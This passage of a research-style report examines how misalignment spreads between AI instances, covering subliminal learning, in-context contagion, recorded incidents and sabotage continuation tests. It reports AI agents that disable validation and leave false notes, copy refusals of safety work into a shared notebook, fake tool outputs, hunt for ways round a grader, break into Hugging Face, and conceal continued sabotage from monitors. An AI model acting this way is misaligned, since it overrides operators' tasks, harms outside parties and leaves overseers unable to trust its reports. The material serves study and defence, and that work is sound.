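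Some of that gap came from the general effect of training on another model's output, not from the teacher's bias. When the agents could investigate before acting, the general effect disappeared but the effect of the bias remained. In that version, 33.9% of the students' episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model tamper with the game to cheat at chess. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. This second result is the closest parallel to context-dependent misalignment, because the student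 learned part of the condition along with the behaviour. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token (roughly, a word or part of a word), which contain much more information than the text alone.

A related effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that a student model can inherit this misalignment from a teacher model even if the student trains only on its own answers and the teacher only scores them. The transfer was stronger than when the student trained on answers the teacher had written. A developer who uses one model to train another therefore can't rely on filtering the text. In the same experiments, training on good examples from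 almost any one subject and type of task easily reversed the misalignment.

A model's descriptions of itself can have a similar effect. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fresh copies of GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on what a misaligned version had written about itself. Their rates of misalignment were slightly higher than that version's.

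Nief and colleagues give reason to doubt how far subliminal learning extends. The experiments they repeated used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect depended on the size of the addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the standing instructions it had trained with, but in only 12.9% without them, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Dang and colleagues found larger effects, as did Dubiński and colleagues, but both groups also trained their students with LoRA, so their results don't show that the effect occurs when all the weights are trained.

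On the other hand, Askin and colleagues cite earlier work on production training in which removing episodes of cheating from the data didn't remove the misalignment that followed. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is also most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as they would if a developer retrained a model on its own deployment records. The risk is therefore plausible for a deployment with weight updates, but nobody can yet estimate its size. None of these results applies directly to a deployment with fixed weights.

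### Habits that pass through context alone

Redwood Research suggests that something like subliminal learning might also happen in context, with an instance continuing a misaligned pattern it finds in shared code.

The most direct evidence concerns conversations between agents. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied what they call subliminal prompting. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as biases spreading from agent to agent. This happened without any training, and according to Papadopoulos and colleagues, neither agent needs to notice it.

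Chang and colleagues ran more than 3,500 games in which three models talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after each game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as Machiavellianism. In games with a ruthless player, Llama 3.3 70B's score on that trait rose by 36 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 6 points when all three players had the same neutral instructions. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 25 points with the ruthless player, but also by 14 without one, so part of the change came from the competition itself. GPT-OSS 120B's score hardly changed, and Qwen 2.5 72B's fell. Repeating the original instructions during the game made the problem worse for most of the models. The scores measure a model's self-description straight after a game, which may not predict how it would act in its next task.

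Emergent misalignment can also arise from examples in context, as Afonin and colleagues showed. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later examined what makes the examples take effect. Liu and colleagues gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to a series of users, with a space for the next answer. In the other, the same words appeared as extracts from documents. The models then answered 64 questions on a range of subjects.

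With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the share of misaligned answers was about 30 percentage points higher when the bad advice appeared as an assistant's answers than when it appeared in documents, where the share stayed below 1%. The difference remained on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger or medicine, where the financial advice produced 28.6% misaligned answers when presented as an assistant's answers and 1.1% when presented as documents. Adding a request to continue in the same style raised the share for the financial documents from 0% to 68%, but adding the same request to sensible advice did not have this effect. So the effect required both a bad example and some sign that the model should continue in the same way.

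The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.5 showed none. When Liu and colleagues asked Grok 4.1 to continue in the same style, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the financial advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% if the advice came from a tool.

These results suggest that compaction summaries and half-finished programs deserve more attention than web pages, which an instance usually consults for information. Summaries and unfinished programs give the instance work to continue, much like the assistant's answers in the experiment. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment tested advice and not long tasks with tools, but a developer can test it with the model it plans to deploy.

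Mallen thinks any misalignment current models pass on this way would probably be minor or easy to notice. The cue might be too subtle for a monitor to detect, but any serious misbehavior it led to would still be visible. That seems right for the models he was writing about in May 2026, but it would hold less well for a model better at concealment.

### The objection that models are stateless

A language model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one call to the next. It sees only its current input, and a fresh instance with a clean input will behave as the model did in testing. Any misalignment that builds up during a deployment would therefore have to reach later calls through their inputs.

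The premise is correct, and it helps the developer. Whatever spreads has to be somewhere in the inputs, where the developer can in principle record it, and removing it should restore the original behaviour. For a simple chat service with no memory or tools, there may be little more to say, except about what users copy from one conversation to another.

But an agent without its notes, repository and messages couldn't do most of its work, so few agents get a clean input. In the virus chain, the software erased each agent's context after every session, but the ideas survived in files. A capable model might also interfere with the systems that serve other instances, and the developer could then no longer trust that those instances' inputs were clean.

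Redwood Research expects the objection to weaken with time, as developers let models draw on more of a company's shared context and perhaps keep learning during use.

### One note and three readers

Suppose a company uses instances of one model to maintain its software. One instance has to get a nightly import of customer records working. A validation step keeps rejecting 40 of the records because they are corrupt, but the instance decides that the step is faulty, switches it off and writes in the project's notes file, "Validation broken, skip for nightly import."

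A week later, a second instance is asked to speed up the import. It reads the notes file, accepts the remark as fact and deletes the validation code, describing the change as "remove broken validation". Clearing the notes file will no longer undo the mistake.

Another team asks a third instance, which has never seen the note, to write an import for payment records. The instance finds a program that has run every night without any reported problems and models the new import on it. Like the original, the new program does no validation and ignores most errors. The habit is now broader than the original mistake, and the false statement that started it appears nowhere in the new code.

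The last reader is an instance that reviews the payment program. It compares the program with the existing import, finds that they match and approves it. To save time in future, it adds a line to the company's review guide telling reviewers not to ask for validation in import jobs, which turns a guess made one evening into an instruction to every reviewing instance.

None of these instances was pursuing a goal of its own, and after the first evening each did something that would look reasonable to a monitor reading only that session. The best chance of catching the error was in the first session, whose context still included the rejected records. If the first instance had wanted to weaken the company's checks, it could have written exactly the same note, so an investigator would need the record of that session to tell a plan from a mistake. A developer who listed only the memory file as a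 channel might have cleared that file in the second week and considered the matter closed, even though the deletion was already in the code and the review guide was still to come.

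## Recorded incidents of spread between AI agents

The import story is invented, and real cases are harder to interpret. Only a few are public. The largest by far took place in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after meeting on a message board that other agents had set up. Two smaller cases also have a reasonably clear channel:

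| Case | What passed between instances | Channel | Scale and duration | Who noticed, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | An extremist persona | Public posts on X, later web search | Unknown number of replies over about 16 hours | Users of X noticed. xAI changed Grok's instructions |
| Claude agents with a shared notebook, 2026 | An objection to part of a task | The notebook | A group of agents over three days | Staff found it in a manual review |
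| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Requests, tools, a false belief, and the plan to attack Hugging Face | Messages in a shared package store | About 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack, over five days | Hugging Face noticed first. Most runs had already ended when it shut out the rest |

### Similar behaviour without contact

Instances of one model often behave alike without any contact. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company without influencing one another. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as the company, and the model assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

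The other three incidents were single runs. In each of the seven runs, one instance worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe, but it was designed to detect signs of internet access and could have missed agents influencing one another.

To classify an incident as spread, investigators need evidence that one instance's output reached another, and some reason to think the second instance would have behaved differently without it. They can get the first from logs, but evidence for the second is much scarcer, and most of the doubts about the cases below come from its absence.

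### Grok's persona

In July 2025, xAI's model Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic replies on X. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a change to the software around the model. The change had been live for 16 hours. Outdated instructions had told Grok to match the tone and context of the posts it answered, so it echoed users' views, including extremist ones.

In a Redwood Research post, Mallen treats the episode as a character trait that spread through the internet during deployment. xAI's account is that every instance had the same faulty instructions and could have picked up the persona directly from users, whereas Mallen's is that Grok's own posts became part of what later instances read and copied. Both could be true, since a model told to imitate its surroundings will also imitate any of its own earlier posts that it encounters. But the instructions seem to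 have been necessary, because the outburst ended after xAI removed them, while X was still full of discussion about it.

An incident a few days later better supports Mallen's reading. Users found that a newer model, Grok 4, sometimes gave its surname as Hitler. xAI explained that the model had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found the viral posts about MechaHitler. In this case, one version's output did reach another version's input and change its answer. xAI responded by adjusting the instructions again.

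Grok wasn't trying to pass on a goal in either episode, and people did much of the spreading by quoting the posts and provoking more. Nobody has published how many replies followed from earlier ones, so we can learn little about R from this case. Mallen adds that his colleague Ryan Greenblatt has sometimes seen similar but less extreme cases in his work with Claude.

### The objection in the notebook

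Anthropic disclosed the second case in its August 2026 Risk Report. Claude agents working on an assigned task shared a notebook, and one of them used it to record an objection to part of the work. Others copied the objection and refused that part too. According to Webull's summary of the disclosure, the people running the agents didn't notice until a manual review three days later. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) treats this as a monitoring failure because people checked the signs of progress, which looked normal, but nobody opened the notebook.

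It isn't obvious that the refusal was misaligned. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's definition, under which a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, allows Claude to decline work openly. The first agent may have done that, since it put its objection where others could read it.

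The copied objections are harder to defend, because an agent that adopts an objection without asking whether it applies isn't exercising much judgement. But this may have been an honest mistake, which the definition excludes on Mowshowitz's reading. The agents would have a weaker defence if they reported the work as complete. Writing a refusal in a file that the operator never opens is not the same as telling the operator about it.

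Mowshowitz's heading for what appears to be this case, "Refusing To Find Innovative Misalignment Techniques", suggests that the agents were refusing safety research. This matters because deliberately poor work on safety research is one of Anthropic's risk pathways. Whatever the agents' motives, the project lost some of its results to refusals, and for three days nobody knew they were missing.

A risk report should count this case as spread even if the refusal was justified, because a bad reason could have spread through the notebook just as easily. It is less certain how much the notebook contributed, since agents with the same weights might each have objected without reading the entry. Anthropic could check this by giving fresh instances the same task without the entry and counting how many still refuse.

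### How a request for help became a message board

The OpenAI case is the best documented of the three. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at the company studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

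The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a piece of software by using one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents from 7 July. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software packages from the same store, where an agent could create a directory whose name the others could read.

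Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and used a directory name to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of this growth occurred because OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

Agents with solvable tasks were less likely to find the board because they had less reason to search their surroundings. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

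About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent began assigning work to other agents, which delegated parts of it in turn. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

### What the agents took from one another

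A mistaken warning may have shaped what followed more than any other message. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out their flags without solving their tasks. But some had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they warned the others that the grader would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's grader didn't, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool a check that didn't exist. New agents learned of the method and the supposed check together, and those convinced that submitting was pointless had little reason to try it.

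Agents also picked up methods from each other. One agent posted a technique for falsifying the tool-call outputs in its own transcript. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had used a technique of this kind, and Wijk and colleagues eventually found it in at least 96 transcripts. All the uses they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler uses, which would be harder to detect.

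Copying can be hard to distinguish from independent invention, as the board's mailboxes show. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, and nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent invented the same kind of mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. Later, an agent inspected a third agent's inbox seven minutes after it was created, wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention, and made its own. An investigator who had only the final count of mailboxes could not tell which were copied and which were invented independently.

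The plan to attack Hugging Face spread in a similar way. On 10 July, one agent posted working login credentials for the site. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent reproduced it and posted the result on the board. Participation then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board. Most hoped to find information about the grader. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 25 as directly assigned and 21 as wanting to help peers, though the investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

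A joining rate of 90% is far higher than the near-zero conversion rates for openly harmful ideas in the coding experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues. If every agent that joined had also recruited others, each would have needed to reach only slightly more than one reader on average for participation to grow. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because joining an attack is easier than becoming an advocate for it and the models differed. The OpenAI agents were also stuck on a problem that the board offered to help with, whereas an agent fixing software has no particular need for an ideology.

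### How much the board changed

Some of the behaviour would probably have happened anyway. On 13 May, an agent in a training run failed to find a file, guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and used an exposed login token to look there. It seems to have thought of this without help from a message board. Redwood Research also reports, in *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs*, that recent models care about raising their peer agents' scores. So the agents may already have been inclined to cheat and to help each other cheat.

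The clearest evidence that contact between agents changed their behaviour comes from agents that had misgivings and then dropped them. One paused because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were also taking part in the attack. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident.

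Some agents damaged their own chances to help the group. Experiments on the grader or the target software could end an agent's run, so coordinators recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to go ahead. One agent promised to take part, tried to postpone, and apparently gave in after another argued that the results would save hundreds of other agents. Many volunteers believed they had already forfeited their score, so they were often giving up less than it seems. One agent deleted its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer because it decided the risk to its task was too high.

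Restraint could also spread through the message board. One agent asked there for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. A few agents read the board and refused to take part in the attack. But only three to six of the agents in the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did. Some instead reported problems to the board, as if it were the proper authority.

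*Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* argues that a single misaligned model is enough to start misalignment spreading if what it leaves behind can influence otherwise aligned models. The OpenAI incident only partly supports this. One request for help started the board, but most of the agents that answered it were already looking for a way to cheat.

### Why wiping the board didn't work

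Agents had been leaving notes on an earlier board in the same store since 12 May, when one asked whether anyone could upload a missing file. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it, which erased all the messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents were communicating through the new store by a different method.

OpenAI's explanation is that the habit had entered the model's weights. The research model's training had included the period when the earlier board was active. OpenAI thinks the agents began using improvised channels by generalising from legitimate teamwork training, and that further training reinforced this. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Clearing the store removed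 what the agents had written, but they kept a general habit of looking for other agents and a place to leave them messages. This differs from passing on a specific idea through training.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found credentials and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. A developer that investigates only the model that caused an incident could miss other models using what it left behind.

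### Who noticed

A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package store as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know the board existed or understand its significance. So information about the spread was available inside the company for weeks but didn't reach people who would have stopped it.

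The attack slowed mostly by accident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process had killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI was alerted to activity in its own systems on 19 July, 68 days after the first note. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, stopped the evaluation and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every version of the research model, but it found another on 29 July.

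OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. When it later ran its current monitoring on the records, it found that this would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

The conditions were also unusual because the agents had impossible tasks and very large budgets, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what happens when customers use ChatGPT, but it is more relevant to internal deployment, where models often work for long periods with fewer safeguards.

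### Errors that carry forward

In July 2026, summaries reportedly carried wrong assumptions forward in test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic left the incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, out of its September review and plans to assess it separately. The reported mechanism resembles the overnight repair example, in which a compaction summary kept a workaround but lost the reasons to doubt it. On its own, this mechanism only prolongs an error within one line of work, and it is not evidence about the model's aims.

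Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident offers firmer evidence that accumulated context can distort a model's judgement. The model attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh instances individual tool results from the incident without the preceding history, and they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The weights were the same, so the difference presumably came from the context, including the model's earlier reasoning. If the original instance had written its conclusion into a shared file, other instances might have started from the same false belief.

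A monitor can also pick up the error from the agent it reviews. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident, because that reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the OpenAI transcripts and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. They worried that reading about collusion might make it more inclined to collude, though they saw no specific case of it lying to them. A developer that uses AI to look for spread therefore has another channel to list, from the transcripts to the monitor.

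### What a catalogue of incidents can miss

The list of cases is short partly because of what people have looked for. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach (how far the agent exceeded its task). Neither score measures whether one agent influenced another, so readers can't use the catalogue to estimate how often spread occurs.

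The record of incidents also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed. A company that publishes little will have a short record whatever its agents are doing, so when a risk report cites the absence of earlier incidents, that absence may reflect limited disclosure.

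### Goals, tactics, errors and tone

Only the OpenAI incident shows a goal spreading, and only in a limited sense. The agents initially aimed to pass their tasks. Many then picked up the aims of attacking Hugging Face and helping the group from the board, and some put the group's interests ahead of their own tasks. But these aims served the evaluation and would have had little point once it was over. Wijk and colleagues found few signs of agents trying to hide from humans, as opposed to automated checks, and nobody has reported an agent on the board trying to spread a lasting ambition. The agents also shared tactics and a consequential error.

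The notebook case is next closest, because an objection can express something the model values. But the objection concerned only one part of one task, and the agents may already have had the same objection before they read it. Grok's replies show a tone and persona spreading. The institute's test runs, as reported, show only errors spreading, and Anthropic's four incidents show no spread between instances.

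None of these cases matches Mallen's scenario, in which one instance develops a long-term goal and recruits others to serve it. But the OpenAI incident undermines his claim that an instance that wants only a good score today gains nothing from recruiting. On the message board, agents that wanted a good score recruited hundreds of others, because they all faced the same obstacle and a general way around it would have helped them all. Short-term goals can therefore spread widely when many instances are stuck on similar problems, which is common when a company gives one model a large batch of related work.

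## Tests of whether a model continues misaligned behaviour

In a continuation test, testers put a model into a task in which an agent has already taken misaligned steps, then record whether the model continues those steps, ignores them or reports them. Because testers decide what the model inherits, they can judge its influence better than investigators can after an incident, when it is rarely possible to tell what an instance would have done without the messages it read.

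Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that once the model believed it had begun an attempt to escape the company's control, it generally continued. Anthropic described this as too much deference to the user, here an earlier instance of the model.

### From a sabotaged record to a grade

Suppose testers want to know whether a model would continue to sabotage research on a lie detector for AI systems. They would go through these steps:

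1. They choose a form of sabotage, such as deleting the test cases on which the detector works well. One AI model writes a record of an agent doing this, complete with tool calls and errors, and another judges whether the record looks real. The first model revises the record until it passes.
2. They cut the record after the sabotage has begun, for example when the agent has deleted the cases but hasn't yet reported any results.
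3. They give everything before the cut to the model under test as prefill, which is text that testers write but present to the model as its own earlier output.
4. The model carries on with the task, and a grader, usually another AI model, judges only what it adds.

A model can report the sabotage by restoring the cases and telling the user what happened, or continue it by deleting more cases. A model that only calculates the detector's accuracy from the remaining cases is harder to grade, because it does nothing new but still gives the user a false result. If a test counts only active continuation, this model gets the same grade as one that restored the cases and told the user.

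The position of the cut also matters, because a later cut gives the model more evidence that something is wrong but also a longer pattern to follow.

### Four Claude models as safety researchers

In April 2026, Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a test in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Each model worked inside Claude Code as a research agent at an AI company and had to complete whole tasks without human help. The 297 scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research and in whether the research threatened the model's continued operation.

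The researchers first gave the models opportunities to sabotage the work without prompting them to. AI graders flagged a few cases, but human reviewers found that these were all grading errors. Earlier models had often refused to do safety research. The two newest models almost never did, although all four sometimes left tasks partly finished.

For the continuation test, the researchers used a separate model to generate the sabotaged records, then cut the records at various points. Some records included the earlier agent's reasoning about the sabotage. For these, the researchers also checked whether a model that continued the sabotage reasoned about it privately while presenting its work as benign.

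| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage | Hid it, among continued cases with inherited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% | 65% |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 3% | 5–8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 Preview | None | 0% | No cases |

The last column matters at least as much as the continuation rate, because when a model hides its sabotage, a person or another instance reading only the output would see nothing wrong. If the models continued records with inherited reasoning at the same rates as other records, Mythos Preview would hide its continued sabotage in about 45 of every 1,000 such runs, compared with two or three for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. Mythos Preview may have been copying the concealment in the records, but the other models inherited similar records and copied it much less.

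The percentages also roughly indicate the number of runs. A single hidden case can make up 8% of a model's continued cases only if there are at least 12 of them, which takes about 300 runs at a continuation rate of 4%. With 300 runs per model, Mythos Preview would have continued the sabotage 21 times and Opus 4.6 nine times. If the two models were equally likely to continue, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. Chance could easily explain the difference between 3% and 4%, and a model with no cases in 300 runs could still have a true rate of up to 1%. The real uncertainty is larger because runs based on the same scenario aren't fully independent. Reviewers should work from the actual counts.

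All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when asked. Opus 4.7 Preview was also notably more likely than the others to raise the possibility of a test without being asked. It had the best score but may also have been the most aware that it was being tested, so its 0% is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Stopping without reporting

Jordan Taylor, also at AISI, had earlier built a smaller test that asked for only one further step. Wang and colleagues' paper, which he co-authored, includes a test of the same design. That test uses 500 synthetic records of agents misbehaving, for example by stealing model weights, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Wang and colleagues cut each record late in the misbehaviour and asked the model for a single continuation. They graded separately whether it continued the misbehaviour and whether it acknowledged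 that the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misaligned behaviour in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. But most models acknowledged the earlier misbehaviour less than 10% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, at about 48%, followed by Haiku 4.5 at 38% and Sonnet 4.5 at 17%.

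Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models, release date predicted the results better than size did. Newer models may be more inclined to return to proper behaviour, or better at recognising misbehaviour. They may also be better at noticing that someone else wrote the text or that they are in a test, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real use.

Stopping misaligned behaviour without reporting it does much less to limit its spread than reporting it. If an instance notices sabotaged code and does its own task properly but doesn't report the code, the sabotage remains there for whoever reads it next.

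Suppose that readers come to the code one at a time, and each one continues the sabotage with probability c, reports it with probability r, or leaves it alone. If someone removes the code as soon as a reader reports it, the chance that a reader continues the sabotage before this happens is

c / (c + r)

With c at 7% and r at 48%, the chance that sabotage resumes is about 13%. With r at 10%, it rises to 41%. Two models with the same continuation rate could therefore differ threefold in how often sabotage resumes, though these figures are only illustrative because they combine results from different models and tests. The formula assumes that reports reach someone who acts on them, but in the OpenAI incident, some agents reported problems only to the message board.

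### What 7% says about real use

Mythos Preview's 7% is the chance that it continues sabotage already in its context. To predict how often this would happen in a deployment, a developer also needs to know how often instances inherit such a context. If one session in 100,000 did, a deployment of 10 million sessions would include 100 such contexts, and the model would continue the sabotage in about seven of them.

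The 7% figure also isn't an estimate of R, because R depends on how many other instances read the work each affected instance leaves behind. If 7% of readers continued the sabotage, it would grow only if each affected instance left unfinished work for more than about 14 others (the 1/p condition from the virus chain). With 20 readers, R would be 1.4. The test also doesn't measure whether the work left by a continuing instance would affect anyone else. If only half of these instances left something effective, the threshold would rise to about 29 readers.

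A single rate also doesn't show how long sabotage lasts within one line of work. If a task goes through ten compactions and the model has an independent 7% chance of continuing the sabotage after each one, the sabotage has less than a 1% chance of surviving the second. If the model instead always continues from 7% of records and never from the rest, 7% of attempts would survive all ten. A test with one handover would give the same result in both cases. Testers could start to tell them apart by running each record several times and checking whether the continuations cluster in a few records.

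UK AISI makes more modest claims for the result. It points out that when several models share a research environment, one may inherit work that another began, and should then notice and correct any sabotage. It also suggests that models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations the other test doesn't cover, but says the relationship is unclear. The evidence for this relationship is weak so far, because none of the four models started any sabotage in that test.

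### Whether the model knows that it didn't write the text

In its April report, Anthropic mentions a finding by an unnamed outside partner that closely matches AISI's result. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue small-scale undermining of AI research. Anthropic considered the finding material but not directly applicable to its risk pathways, because the test used artificial prefills of bad behaviour.

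A model may recognise an artificial prefill, an ability known as prefill awareness. It might then behave well because it suspects a test, or continue the misaligned behaviour because it doesn't take the situation seriously. In both cases, its behaviour would be a poor guide to what it does with its own earlier work.

After the continuation test, Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 said no for 88% of the records. This doesn't show that it can reliably recognise messages it didn't write, because there was no comparison with misaligned records that it had written, which are hard to obtain. Some models also deny writing their own work. Opus 4.6 did so for most of its successful solutions in a separate test on coding tasks.

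To get a proper comparison, the researchers used harmless choices, such as between knitting and origami. They selected questions on which a model's preference was stable, inserted text arguing for the other option as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 34% of cases when it was in the model's reasoning, 35% when it opened the answer, and 9% when it was an earlier turn in the conversation. The model never denied writing text that it had written itself.

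Models often returned to their usual preference without recognising that text had been inserted, and across models the rates of detection and return were almost uncorrelated. When the researchers used moral questions and statements about seeking power, and inserted the text into the model's reasoning, Opus 4.5 rejected the inserted position 87% of the time, compared with 49% for the harmless choices, while its detection fell to about chance. It treated the text as a leading question or as its own mistake. This is somewhat reassuring for continuation tests, since it suggests that a model can resist a bad prefill without recognising it as one.

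Whether a model recognises inserted text also depends on how testers ask. In tests on ordinary work and chats, accuracy fell to near chance for almost every model when the question didn't mention that someone might have inserted text. When testers simply asked models to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, the models almost never mentioned the replacement. But a model could notice something without mentioning it, so silence doesn't prove that the prefill worked.

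Testers can remove some of the clues that a model didn't write the text. The software Wang and colleagues used had left hidden tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags changed its answers about ordinary chats by 24 percentage points. In the experiment on preferences, they also gave the writer of the inserted text five examples of Opus 4.5's own answers to imitate. Detection then fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two positions.

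Kirk and colleagues found low prefill awareness in all four of their models, so models recognising the prefill is probably a smaller problem for their results than models recognising the test.

In real use, other instances and people write shared code and messages. An instance that recognises this text as someone else's is correct, so a test of these channels shouldn't disguise the text as the instance's own. Disguise is appropriate for testing whether an instance continues its own work, including after compaction. Liu and colleagues' experiment with reckless advice suggests that models follow bad examples more readily when the examples appear as their own answers, so prefill may overstate the effect of a document with the same content. Prefill may still understate the effect of another agent that can argue back.

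### Role-play and obedience

A model may continue sabotage even if achieving the result of the sabotage isn't one of its goals. Models are good at playing the characters that a text suggests, and the preceding history may suggest a saboteur. Or the model may infer from the history that the user wants the work done this way.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 scenarios in which three harmful actions had already occurred, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. The model then chose one of four next steps, two safe and two unsafe. With neutral instructions, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

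The added sentence had little effect after a safe history, when 16 of the 17 models chose an unsafe step no more than 7% of the time. The strongest models' choices therefore changed only when the added sentence followed a harmful history. For some other models, the harmful history alone was enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe step 76% of the time with neutral instructions, though this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options. Smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose safe steps even with the added sentence.

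Choosing from a list with reasoning switched off is very different from doing a long task with tools, and few developers would tell an agent to stay consistent with misconduct. But they may well tell it to follow a project's existing conventions or carry on with the plan in a summary, and those instructions could have a similar effect if the conventions or plan are bad. A continuation rate measured under neutral instructions may therefore greatly underestimate the rate in deployments that use such instructions.

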